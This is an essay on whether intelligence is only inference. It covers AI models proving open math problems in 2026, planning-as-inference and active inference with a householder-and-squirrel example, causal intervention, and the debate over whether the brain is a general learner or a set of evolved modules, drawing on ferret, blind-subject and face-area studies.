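The clearest cases of new ideas without new observations come from mathematics, and in 2026 machines produced many of them. On 6 October OpenAI released results from an internal model on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each took between 1 and 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It also counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. This matters because a program can sometimes find a counterexample by checking cases one by one, but it cannot prove a statement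 about infinitely many cases that way.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns lists of equations that each give the difference between two unknowns, such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, with numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations. According to the conjecture, if the clock has enough hours, even finding values that satisfy 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

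Proofs in this area depend on codes, ways of writing out a possible answer with so much repetition that a few spot checks will expose an error. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the paper on the night of its release. Aaronson (2026) quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* as saying that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called the code "alien craziness", and it was neither of the two she knew from earlier attempts.

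Three weeks later she had studied the proof with Khot and other specialists. In the summary of a lecture, which Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard code that records whether the number of ones is odd in every group of bits in a message. Researchers had also used noise tests for decades to check how an encoding behaves under small random disturbances. The new code's tree-like structure avoids the obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts with known codes. Her later description makes the idea seem less alien, but it was still new, because specialists who knew both the code and the test had failed to combine them successfully.

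Mathematicians disagree more openly about an earlier case. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that it showed models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Washington University in St. Louis' *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore* instead describes it as recombination, a difficult but natural extension of a construction that Erdős had used.

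Aschieri's *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?* draws a similar line between analytic intelligence, which modifies known concepts, and synthetic intelligence, which forms new general ones. The line is hard to apply because nearly every new concept looks like a combination of old ones once somebody has explained it. The same expert placed the Unique Games code on different sides of the line within a month.

The model made no new observations while it worked on either problem, so the ideas came from computation on what it already had, which included much of published mathematics. The specialists had read the relevant papers too, but that had not been enough. Strictly speaking, the proofs were always within the model's prior, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. They were extremely improbable, yet the model found them within a few million tokens. It is difficult to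 say how much of that was trial and error. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues object to the company calling these compressed summaries "reasoning traces".

### Is search a second ingredient?

The best reason to regard search as inference under limited computation is that it finds only what already followed from the information the searcher had. More computing power and better learning both reduce the need for search. AlphaGo Zero's network learned much of what its search discovered, and the theorem about speed-up makes the trade-off between learning and search precise. On this account, a reasoner with limited computation uses search to get closer to what one with unlimited computation would have believed immediately.

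All of that is true, but only a reasoner with unlimited computing power could do without search. Such a reasoner would play perfect chess without any skill at finding moves. Every intelligent system that exists has to search for good moves or solutions, and a large part of what people call intelligence is being good at this. So any real system needs search as well as inference from experience, although search works badly without that inference.

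A defender can still try to count search as inference by treating each calculation as an experiment. Before examining a line of play, the reasoner estimates how likely it is to improve her choice, and she examines the most promising line first. Achille and Soatto show that when a system can forecast the gains from further effort, there is a best order in which to search and a best time to stop. The forecasts are ordinary inference, but the rule for using them also depends on the value of a better answer and the harm from delay, which vary with the reasoner's situation and aims. Soatto's example is a zebra drinking at a pond, which risks being caught by a predator if it stays and going thirsty if it leaves. The zebra can estimate from evidence how near the lions are, but when it should stop drinking also depends on how much it needs the water.

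## Can goals and actions be reduced to inference?

One can write the choice of an action as an inference problem, but only by specifying the goal first. The mathematics is sound and engineers use it, but it does not explain why an agent wants one outcome rather than another, because beliefs alone never determine what to do.

### The same beliefs and opposite wishes

Suppose the householder has found out that a squirrel is making the noise in her roof. She and her son agree about squirrels. If they play loud music in the loft, the squirrel will leave with probability 0.9, and if they put out nuts, it will leave with probability 0.2. But she wants it to go and he wants it to stay. In decision theory, the value of an action a is the utility U of each possible outcome o, weighted by the probability of that outcome:

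EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If each assigns a utility of one to the outcome they want and zero to the other, the music is worth 0.9 to her and 0.1 to him, and the nuts are worth 0.2 to her and 0.8 to him. She should play the music and he should put out the nuts, even though they agree on every probability. More evidence about squirrels won't resolve this difference, because it comes from what they want.

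Their wishes surely came from experience too, as a defender of the inference view can point out. Her ancestors did better in quiet, dry shelters, and he has read a lot of books about animals. But that doesn't make the wishes inferences. A wish isn't true or false, so evidence can't make it more likely to be true.

### Planning as inference

The usual reply is mathematical. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats the action as a hidden variable with its own prior. The planner assumes that it has reached the goal and infers which actions led there. If the householder gives each action a prior of 0.5 and assumes that the squirrel has left, the probability that she played music is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. If her son assumes that it has stayed, the probability that he used the nuts is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. Bayes' rule gives both probabilities, but it doesn't determine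 which outcome to assume.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, covers goals that come in degrees. He adds a variable O that equals one if a step went well, and defines its probability as

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s. A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards have to be zero or less, which anyone can arrange by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. For a single decision with equal priors, Bayes' rule then gives

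P(a | s, O = 1) = exp(r(s, a)) / Σ exp(r(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. If two actions have rewards of 0 and −2, the better one gets a probability of 0.88. If the stakes are five times as high, it gets 0.99995. For a plan with many steps,

P(path | every step went well) ∝ P(path) × exp(total reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In a world without chance, the most probable path is the one with the highest total reward. Finding the best plan and finding the likeliest explanation of success are then the same calculation.

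The definition of O introduced the reward. Levine grants that this definition may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary", and justifies it by the results. The agent never observes O but assumes that it equals one. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, classes such variables as "fictitious observations". The same formulas would work equally well with the son's own rewards.

Conditioning on success also goes wrong when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, and a gamble has an even chance of 0 or −10. The gamble is much worse, since its average reward is −5. But the probability of O is exp(−1), or 0.37, for the safe action and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−10), or 0.50, for the gamble. The method therefore gives the gamble a probability of 0.58. An agent that assumes success infers that if it gambled, it won. Levine describes such an agent as assuming more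 control over events than it has. His remedy is to hold the outcome probabilities fixed and infer only the action, which lowers the gamble's probability to 0.02.

Tolpin gets the same figure by inferring a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and making each policy's log probability rise with its average reward. Over several steps, the two methods can differ a lot. Suppose an agent can end a game and collect a reward of 1, or wait, which earns nothing and lets the game continue with probability 0.9. Tolpin's method gives waiting a probability of 0.27. The objective behind Levine's remedy gives it 0.78, because that objective also rewards random behaviour and a longer game gives more opportunities for it. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) observes that different types of inference give different planners. Choosing between them requires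 judging their plans by a standard from outside inference, such as expected reward.

### Expecting what one wants

Active inference, the theory of action that Friston and others have built on free energy, has no separate variable for success. Instead, the agent has a second distribution over observations, p̃(o), which gives high probabilities to the observations it prefers. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy:

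G(a) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − expected information gain

E is an average over the observations the agent thinks the action will lead to. The first term is low when the agent prefers those observations. The information gain is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about hidden causes.

Suppose that the householder and her son each give their preferred outcome a probability of 0.95 under p̃, and that neither action would teach them anything.

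| | Her: music | Her: nuts | Him: music | Him: nuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability, assuming success | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Expected free energy (lower is better) | 0.35 | 2.41 | 2.70 | 0.64 |

All three methods yield the same recommended actions because they encode the same preferences. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), one can read the preference distribution as proportional to the exponential of a reward. Taking the distribution's logarithm recovers the reward, plus a constant. Because this translation works in both directions, it supports reducing these expectations to preferences as much as the reverse.

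The householder also has two probabilities for the same event. Under p̃ the squirrel leaves with probability 0.95, but she forecasts that it will leave with probability 0.2 if she puts out nuts. The theory requires both numbers, and evidence about squirrels should change only the forecast.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare the two methods in detail in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. They note that solving a "value-free" inference problem does not by itself lead to adaptive behaviour. Levine's method puts value into the likelihood of O and leaves the agent's model of the world unbiased, while active inference puts value into the prior, which biases the model towards pleasant outcomes. When Millidge and colleagues moved the value in active inference from the prior to the likelihood, they recovered Levine's objective exactly, provided that the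 agent in Levine's version can see the full state of the world. Active inference adds an information gain term, which leads the agent to seek informative observations, whereas Levine's agent explores only by acting at random.

Someone still has to specify p̃. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that how to do this has had "hardly any attention". They compare agents with strict and softer goals, with and without intermediate goals. Programmers have to make these choices because the agents do not simply infer their goals.

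### Why not sit in a dark room?

An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise could find a dark, silent room and stay there. In 2012 Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed this dark-room problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its senses. A creature whose model predicts a varied world will find a dark room very surprising and leave, while some animals that evolved in caves will not. Thornton objects that if the theory lets us credit an animal with whatever model fits its behaviour, it is true by definition, and if it doesn't, it implies that animals behave stupidly. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. He says the principle characterises living things and is not a mechanism. This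 answers the dark-room problem only for the claim that inference is a useful description.

The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the dispute in 2020 with *The Dark Room Problem*. Hunger in a dark room gets steadily worse, which makes it easy to predict, so it doesn't explain why a person who minimises prediction error would leave. If she leaves because she predicts that she won't linger in dark rooms, then a similar prediction could explain anything she does. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it "self-reinforcing". Noam Chomsky objected that the term explains nothing because it could be applied to any action.

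Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that agents need "optimistic predictions". During a famine, the body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, with such high confidence, or "precision", that the mismatch leads to foraging instead of a revised prediction. They claim that the theory is testable, because once researchers have specified an organism, its surroundings and the states it must stay in to survive, everything else should follow. This is a good reply to the charge of triviality when researchers do fix those states in advance, but specifying the states already builds in what the organism wants. Even a defender of the free-energy approach may dislike the word "optimism": *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about sitting in them.

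Sun and Firestone's reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, gives a more damaging example. A woman on her way to a party predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to watch her. If predictions worked as goals, hers should make her drink more. A defender could say that her brain also holds a more confident prediction that she will stay sober. But then one state represents what will probably happen and another drives her to prevent it, which is the distinction between belief and desire.

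Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, explain why one state cannot easily be both a belief and a desire. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. Active inference makes a prediction act like a desire by giving it high precision, which reduces the weight given to evidence against it. Someone reaching for a mug would have to predict that her hand was already on it and largely ignore signals that it wasn't. But people track their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues add that people with addictions can crave a drug that they expect not to enjoy. One possible solution they see is for models to keep predictions about the world separate from predictions about the agent's own actions, though the unification would then be only partial.

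More recent defences go some way in that direction. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) explains desire by "first priors", predictions that take priority over others. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) calls the division between belief and desire unnecessary, and treats desire as an inference from the agent's general emotional state down to its confidence in particular courses of action. These may be good theories of how desires work in the brain, but a prediction that has priority because it guides action, and that contrary evidence doesn't revise, is what most people mean by a desire.

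### Choosing what to experience

Bayes' rule describes how to update on data once they have arrived. An agent that can act also has some choice over which data arrive, and choosing well can save it a great deal of time. Under the householder's original priors and likelihoods for a branch, mice and a squirrel, her first bang on the ceiling had an expected information gain of only 0.16 bits. She could instead have sprinkled flour on the loft floor and looked for tracks in the morning. If a branch leaves no tracks and she can tell a squirrel's from a mouse's, the expected gain would have been 1.49 bits, about nine times as much, and she would have known which of the three it was.

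Statisticians have designed experiments this way since Dennis Lindley's work in 1956. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the information term in active inference to that work. The calculation uses only beliefs, so it belongs to inference, but it doesn't settle whether the householder should go up the ladder with the flour. If she is moving out tomorrow, the flour still offers 1.49 bits, but she has no use for them. An agent that maximised information gain alone would climb up anyway. Such curiosity is either a want in itself or a rule of thumb that works because knowledge is so often useful.

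Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, use this information term to answer the dark-room problem. An agent that minimises its prediction errors over a long future has to learn about the world now, even if exploring brings more surprises at first. They hold that the drive to explore arises naturally from the mathematics. However, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), which they cite, finds that the most direct extension of free energy into the future gives the information term the opposite sign, so that an agent would avoid observations likely to change its mind. Curiosity in active inference therefore depends on choosing a formula that rewards gaining information. Sun and Firestone also doubt that a long view explains every case, and give the example of a dying patient who finally takes an exciting trip.

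LeCun describes curiosity more simply in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. He says an agent should estimate how reliable its predictions are, try the actions whose results it is unsure of, and correct its model if it was wrong. Babies of about eight months drop toy after toy from a high chair and watch them fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall like the toys. An agent that followed this advice literally would toss coins for ever, because it can never be sure how the next toss will land. An agent that seeks information gain would have no reason to keep tossing a coin it knows to be fair, because another toss won't change its beliefs about anything else.

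### Seeing and doing

Some questions cannot be answered by observation alone, however much of it there is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given that one observes x, from P(y | do(x)), its probability given that one intervenes to make x happen. Suppose a survey finds squirrels in the roofs of 60 per cent of houses with a bird feeder and 20 per cent of houses without one. Perhaps feeders attract squirrels, or perhaps squirrels live in the woods, and the people who put up feeders are wildlife lovers who live nearby.

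| Share of houses with squirrels | If feeders attract them | If the woods explain both |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with a feeder | 60% | 60% |
| Houses without a feeder | 20% | 20% |
| Houses whose feeder someone takes down | 20% | 60% |

The two hypotheses give every possible survey of feeders and squirrels the same probability, so by Bayes' rule no such survey, however large, changes the odds between them. Taking down the feeders at a hundred randomly chosen houses would soon show which hypothesis is right, since one predicts squirrels in about 20 of those houses and the other in about 60. A survey that also recorded the woods might help if some houses near them had no feeder, but only assuming that no other unrecorded factor was involved.

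Planning by conditioning on success runs into a related problem. Deciding to gamble gives no evidence about how the dice will fall, although learning that the gamble paid off does. Levine's remedy is to freeze the outcome probabilities so that the planner doesn't treat its assumption of success as evidence about the dice.

None of this refutes the inference view, because the hypotheses can be causal models. An experiment then supplies likelihoods of the form P(y | do(x)), and Bayes' rule still applies. These points do show that the amount of experience matters less than whether it includes the results of interventions. The learner need not perform the interventions itself. A language model trained only on text has access to reports of millions of other people's experiments, which is one reason it can learn that taking aspirin relieves a headache. LeCun likewise accepts that astronomers have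 built models that are "kind of causal", although they cannot move the planets.

### Prediction as one part of a larger whole

LeCun makes prediction central to intelligence but does not claim that it is all of intelligence. In his account, an intelligent system needs a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action the system might take. The system can then specify a goal state and search for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead there. People do this when they plan in unfamiliar situations. He also argues that a good model of chemical compounds would let chemists work backwards from a desired property to the changes that would produce it.

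On this definition, learning the world model is inference from experience, planning is search, and the desired state comes from somewhere else, as the reward does in AIXI. LeCun expects people to keep choosing the goals of even very capable machines, which makes sense only if a machine can be highly intelligent without choosing its own goals.

He also argues that a good model must leave things out. The law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas ignores the position of every molecule, and it works because nobody could predict those positions anyway. He puts keeping what helps prediction and dropping what cannot be predicted "at the root of intelligence". This is a sensible rule for learning physics, but what a planner should represent also depends partly on its goals. The householder has no use for the pattern on her wallpaper, even though it is perfectly predictable. She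 does need to consider next month's interest rate, which is hard to predict, because it could determine whether she keeps the house.

Researchers who study embodied cognition, the idea that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, raise a different objection to explaining intelligence as prediction. They argue that living things get much of their competence from how their bodies fit the places they live in. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described a tick that waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then lets go. This can be called a very crude prediction that blood is passing below, and it works because the tick is already hanging above a place where mammals pass. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built legs that walked down a gentle slope with no motor or computer. Their weight and shape produced the walking motion without any prediction.

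Supporters of active inference can answer that the body is part of the model. In the conversation about the dark room, Clark counts an agent's bodily form and mechanics as part of its initial model. But by that standard, McGeer's legs contain a model of the slope, in about the sense that Friston's rock "knows" about temperature. There is a similar problem with treating a thermostat's setting as a prediction of the room's temperature, as some writers do. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room that has stayed at 15 all winter, the prediction has been wrong for months, yet nobody thinks the thermostat should revise its setting.

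The embodied argument is convincing for movement and survival, but weaker for general intelligence. The models that proved theorems in 2026 had no bodies to move or keep alive. They learned from text written by people with bodies, so their abilities may derive partly from human embodiment, but they wrote the proofs using only that text and their own computation.

### A theory of belief

What people want depends on inference more than the squirrel example suggests. The boy wants to buy nuts only because he has inferred that they will keep the squirrel in the roof. After a week of scratching above his bed, he may also find that he likes squirrels less than he thought. Van de Cruys and colleagues rightly stress that people often learn what they value by watching what they do, and that a child who thinks of herself as a mathematical whiz may give up her ambitions in mathematics when the evidence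 goes against them. Most particular wants probably depend on inference in one of these ways. But when the boy infers that he dislikes the noise, the inference reveals a fact about him without creating it.

The inference view is therefore a theory of how intelligence forms beliefs, including beliefs about what one's actions will do and what one will enjoy. It becomes a theory of action when combined with a goal and a rule for choosing between actions, such as maximising expected utility. Its defenders can accept this and would only have to give up their strongest claim, that intelligence is nothing but inference, because the same competence can serve opposite goals. A locksmith, for example, needs the same skill to open a door for its owner as for a burglar.

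## Is the human brain one general learner or many specialised ones?

The human brain seems to be a general learner that starts from specialised wiring. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can learn about sights, sounds and words in similar ways, but innate connections strongly affect what each part of it does. More of the wiring below the cortex is innate, including much of what makes a person hungry, frightened or disgusted.

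### Evolved modules and a universal learning machine

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe the mind as a set of information-processing machines that natural selection designed to solve the problems of our hunter-gatherer ancestors. These problems, such as recognising faces, judging threats, learning a language and navigating, recurred over many generations and affected how many children people had. On this view, which psychologists call evolved modularity, all normal people develop the same circuits, many of which deal with only one kind of problem. Cosmides and Tooby have suggested that there are hundreds or thousands of them. They regard newer skills, such as driving and mathematics, as by-products.

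Tooby and Cosmides (2015) reject the view that the mind begins almost blank and acquires its contents through a few all-purpose procedures. They call it the most consequential of the mistaken assumptions behind traditional social science. They prefer William James's idea that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, which people overlook because they work effortlessly. For example, a dung fly and a human being can both smell dung, but the fly should approach and lay her eggs while the human should keep away. Nothing in the smell determines which response is right, so the difference must come from their neural circuits. This is true, but it supports innate wants better than innate ways of reasoning, because an all-purpose learner with a built-in dislike of the smell would keep away too.

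Fodor made "module" a standard term with *The Modularity of Mind* in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, later writers such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers extended modules to all of thought, but Fodor limited them to fairly low-level systems for perception and language. So even if people have an innate module for recognising faces, they might use something quite general to choose a mortgage.

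In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell takes nearly the opposite view from Cosmides and Tooby, proposing that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms. The innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout that acts as a prior, and a small library of simple circuits. He has since described general learning algorithms as approximations to Bayesian inference, and argued that they gain new abilities automatically as they grow. He considers the success of large language models the best confirmation of this. Their success shows that a simple learning rule can build very complicated circuits, which many people used to doubt, but it doesn't show that the brain builds its circuits that way.

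Cannell also argues that the genome, at less than a gigabyte, is far too small to list the brain's connections, so genes can only describe how to build large areas out of repeating patterns. But a genome of that size still has plenty of room for innate modules. A thousand modules of 10 kilobytes each would take up 10 megabytes, a little over one per cent of the genome, and 10 kilobytes is ample for a rule such as "look at two dark patches above a third".

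### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Cannell's best-known evidence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the relay station that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input. In an ordinary visual cortex, cells that respond to edges at the same angle sit together, and these clusters form an orderly map. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found a similar map in the rewired auditory cortex (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, 2000).

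Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, rewired only one side of the brain to test whether ferrets could see with the rewired auditory cortex. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, they trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side received a light and right when they heard a sound. They then presented a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, whereas they should have gone right if they took the light for a sound. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely removed their ability to detect that light, though they could still detect sounds.

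Cannell admits that the rewired cortex did not work as well as a normal visual cortex, and suggests that the crude surgery may be to blame. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, make the more basic objection that the auditory cortex applied an ability it already had to a new kind of input, rather than gaining a new ability. The ferrets only had to notice a light and go left, so the experiment did not test whether they used the map of angles. Auditory and visual cortex also have similar circuits to begin with, and nobody knows whether visual input would have had the same effect on the frontal cortex, which has a different structure.

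If they are right, the claim that any piece of cortex can learn anything is false. But their explanation also gives little support to evolved modularity, because it implies that the areas for sight and hearing process whatever signals they receive in much the same way. Sur and his colleagues had already suggested this.

### Visual cortex without sight

People born blind provide a test that needs no surgery. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, listen to complex sounds or work with language and numbers. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes. Cannell cites brain scans from 2011 which suggest that they process these echoes mainly in the visual cortex. Activity might be only a side effect, so researchers have also disrupted the area with magnetic pulses through the skull. Makin and Krakauer report that pulses at the back of the head doubled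 blind readers' errors in Braille, compared with pulses into the air. In another study, pulses there impaired the ability to process word meanings.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex has changed its function. Sighted people's visual cortex may already receive some signals about touch and sound, which simply become stronger when the eyes send none. The effect of a magnetic pulse can also spread to other brain areas. They are especially suspicious because the pulses disrupted Braille reading more when applied to the back of the head than when applied over the area that handles touch in the reading hand. But this would not be surprising if the visual cortex was helping with the words rather than the dots, as the study of word meanings suggests.

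One of Cannell's critics asked why, if the cortex is so adaptable, another region doesn't take over when one is damaged. Cannell replied that this happens all the time, though relearning is slow. But most children who have a stroke around the time of birth, when the brain should be at its most adaptable, are left with lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception. Makin and Krakauer describe a person born without a left temporal lobe, which is usually important for language, who processes language in the corresponding areas on the right. Those areas play some part in language in most people, however, so the function was not entirely new to them.

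### Evidence for specialised machinery

Brain damage can remove one ability and spare another that seems very similar. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, may be unable to recognise their own families yet have little trouble with objects. In 1993 McNeil and Warrington described a man with this condition who took up sheep farming and learned to tell his sheep apart by their faces. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997) studied C.K., a man with the opposite problem, who recognised faces normally after a head injury but struggled with everyday objects. When he looked at a painting of a face made of fruit and vegetables, he saw the face but not the vegetables.

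These cases are good evidence that the adult brain handles faces and objects partly in different places, but not that evolution separated the two. Cannell compares learned skills to software, which a computer loses along with the hardware that stores it. Damage to a literate adult's reading area impairs reading, although nobody is born with a reading area.

Face areas, reading areas and many others also appear in nearly the same place in everyone. One critic pointed out that artificial networks usually distribute their skills differently each time they train from a new random starting point, so we might expect a general learner to vary more from person to person. Cannell answered that distance from the sensory inputs could explain much of the pattern, since the areas closest to the visual input become visual. The reading area supports his answer, because its consistent location cannot reflect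 an innate reading module. But something innate must still fix the layout that keeps these locations consistent.

Newborn animals are harder for Cannell to explain. A foal can walk and follow its mother within hours of birth, with very little time to learn. Cannell attributes these skills to ready-made circuits in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. He adds that rabbits depend much less on their cortex for movement than large primates do. This is a reasonable defence of his view of the cortex, but in making it he concedes that parts of the brain contain complicated innate skills.

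Human infants become more specialised as they learn. Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson found in 2002 that six-month-olds could tell apart both human and monkey faces, while nine-month-olds and adults could tell apart only human faces. Psychologists call this loss of unused distinctions perceptual narrowing. Its direction seems to depend on experience. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, cite a finding that monkeys prefer to look at the faces of whatever species they saw early in life, even over the faces of other monkeys. A general learner that saw only one species early on would narrow in the same way.

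### Do face areas need experience of faces?

If the brain evolved a module for recognising any particular kind of thing, it probably evolved one for faces, because faces matter so much to social animals. Several areas of the adult brain respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. The best known is the fusiform face area, near the base of the brain.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaque monkeys without letting them see faces, apart from some pictures during later tests. The staff wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The three had toys, frequent play and plenty to look at. The researchers compared these monkeys' brain scans with those of four monkeys raised normally. By 200 days of age, the normally raised monkeys all had clear face patches, areas that responded more to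 faces than to objects. The face-deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent patches or none, though their areas for hands, bodies and scenes were normal. When pictures contained both faces and hands, the normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces and the deprived ones more at the hands.

There were only three monkeys, but the difference was clear in all of them. A believer in innate modules could still argue that they were born with face areas and lost them through disuse. Disuse can have similar effects. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months, the great majority of cells in the primary visual cortex ended up responding only to the other eye, whereas many cells in a normal kitten respond to both. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found face patches at birth or a genetic marker for them, and that an innate area which needs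 experience to survive is hard to distinguish from a learned one. They call the hypothesis of innate categories "essentially unfalsifiable". Deprivation experiments may indeed be unable to falsify it, but a face patch in a newborn that had never seen a face would be strong evidence for it.

Experiments on people born blind appear to contradict the result from monkeys. Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, had 15 blind people handle 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes in a scanner. The faces produced a selective response in the same area as in sighted people, about as strong as when sighted people handled the models. The area did not prefer eggs and spheres to cubes, so it was not just responding to curved shapes. In a further test, described in MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even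 in people born blind*, the researchers trained a computer model on sighted people to predict where the face response would be from how activity there correlated with activity elsewhere in the brain. The model accurately predicted the location in blind people. Nancy Kanwisher, who led the research, suggests that connections present at birth may help determine what the area does.

The two findings are compatible. Blind people still touch their own faces every day, and usually other people's at some point, so the study shows that the area can develop without the sight of faces, but not that it can develop without any experience of them. Arcaro and colleagues tested their monkeys only with pictures, so we don't know how the monkeys' brains would have responded to touching a face. The results may also differ because one study tested humans and the other tested monkeys.

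The result from blind people is a bigger problem for Arcaro and colleagues' explanation of where face areas form. They had proposed that animals look straight at faces, which repeatedly activates the cortex that handles the centre of the visual field, but people born blind have no visual field. Arcaro and Livingstone now suggest that the brain's maps for different senses are aligned early on, so that the area for central vision tends to connect with the area for touch on the face. They present this as speculation, but it fits Kanwisher's emphasis on connections. Both sides therefore accept that the wiring is innate and important, but they disagree about whether any of it evolved specifically for faces.

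More recent studies have looked for the earliest signs of face areas in infants. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, combined two sets of scans of infants watching films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The fusiform face area responded selectively to faces even in the youngest group, aged two to five months. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024), which used electrodes on the scalp, found responses to faces only after four months, but *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (2026) supports the earlier date. An early start makes slow learning less plausible, but it does not rule out learning, because a two-month-old has already spent many hours looking at faces.

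Adults blind from birth can also learn to recognise faces from sounds that encode the shapes in a picture. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Arbel, Heimler and Amedi, 2022), the trained adults' fusiform gyrus, the fold of cortex that contains the face area, responded more to faces than to other things encoded in the same way. The area can evidently process information about faces from several senses. But these adults, too, had touched faces all their lives, so the experiment can't establish whether the area's stronger response to faces was innate.

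An artificial network makes the evidence even harder to interpret. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed every picture containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The network still developed a part that responded selectively to faces, though it was less specialised than usual, and it could tell faces apart with no significant loss of accuracy. AlexNet had no built-in face module, so the selectivity must have come from what it had learned about other objects. A face area in a brain with no experience of faces could have the same origin. The deprived monkeys showed no face selectivity this clear, perhaps because a scan can detect only large clusters of selective cells.

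### A general rule that starts from innate wiring

Arcaro and Livingstone explain how a general learning rule could produce specialised areas in the same places in everyone. Before birth, chemical gradients lay out maps in which neighbouring points in the field of view connect to neighbouring parts of the cortex. The parts for central vision respond best to small, curved shapes, and those for the edges of vision to large, straight ones. Infants look directly at things that move or reward them, which often means faces. Faces therefore repeatedly activate the central part of the map, which strengthens the connections that respond to them. Scenes extend to the edges of vision, so the areas for scenes develop in the parts of the map for the edges.

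None of these steps needs an innate template of a face, and the same process works for things that evolution could not have prepared the brain for. Children who played a lot of Pokémon developed brain areas that responded selectively to its characters. Young monkeys that learned to distinguish human symbols developed areas for the symbols, again in consistent places.

This account is convincing for the visual cortex. Arcaro and Livingstone extend it to language, arguing that brains did not need to evolve special circuits for grammar because languages evolved to be easy for brains to learn. They have much less direct evidence for this. Their account also explains little about emotions and motives, which are a large part of what Cosmides and Tooby mean by modules. Cannell agrees that much of the reward system is innate. He also acknowledges that his theory always leaves "room to smuggle in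 arbitrary innate functionality via the prior", but he expects the prior to be tiny compared with what the brain learns. His dispute with Cosmides and Tooby is therefore about how much is innate, and in which parts of the brain.

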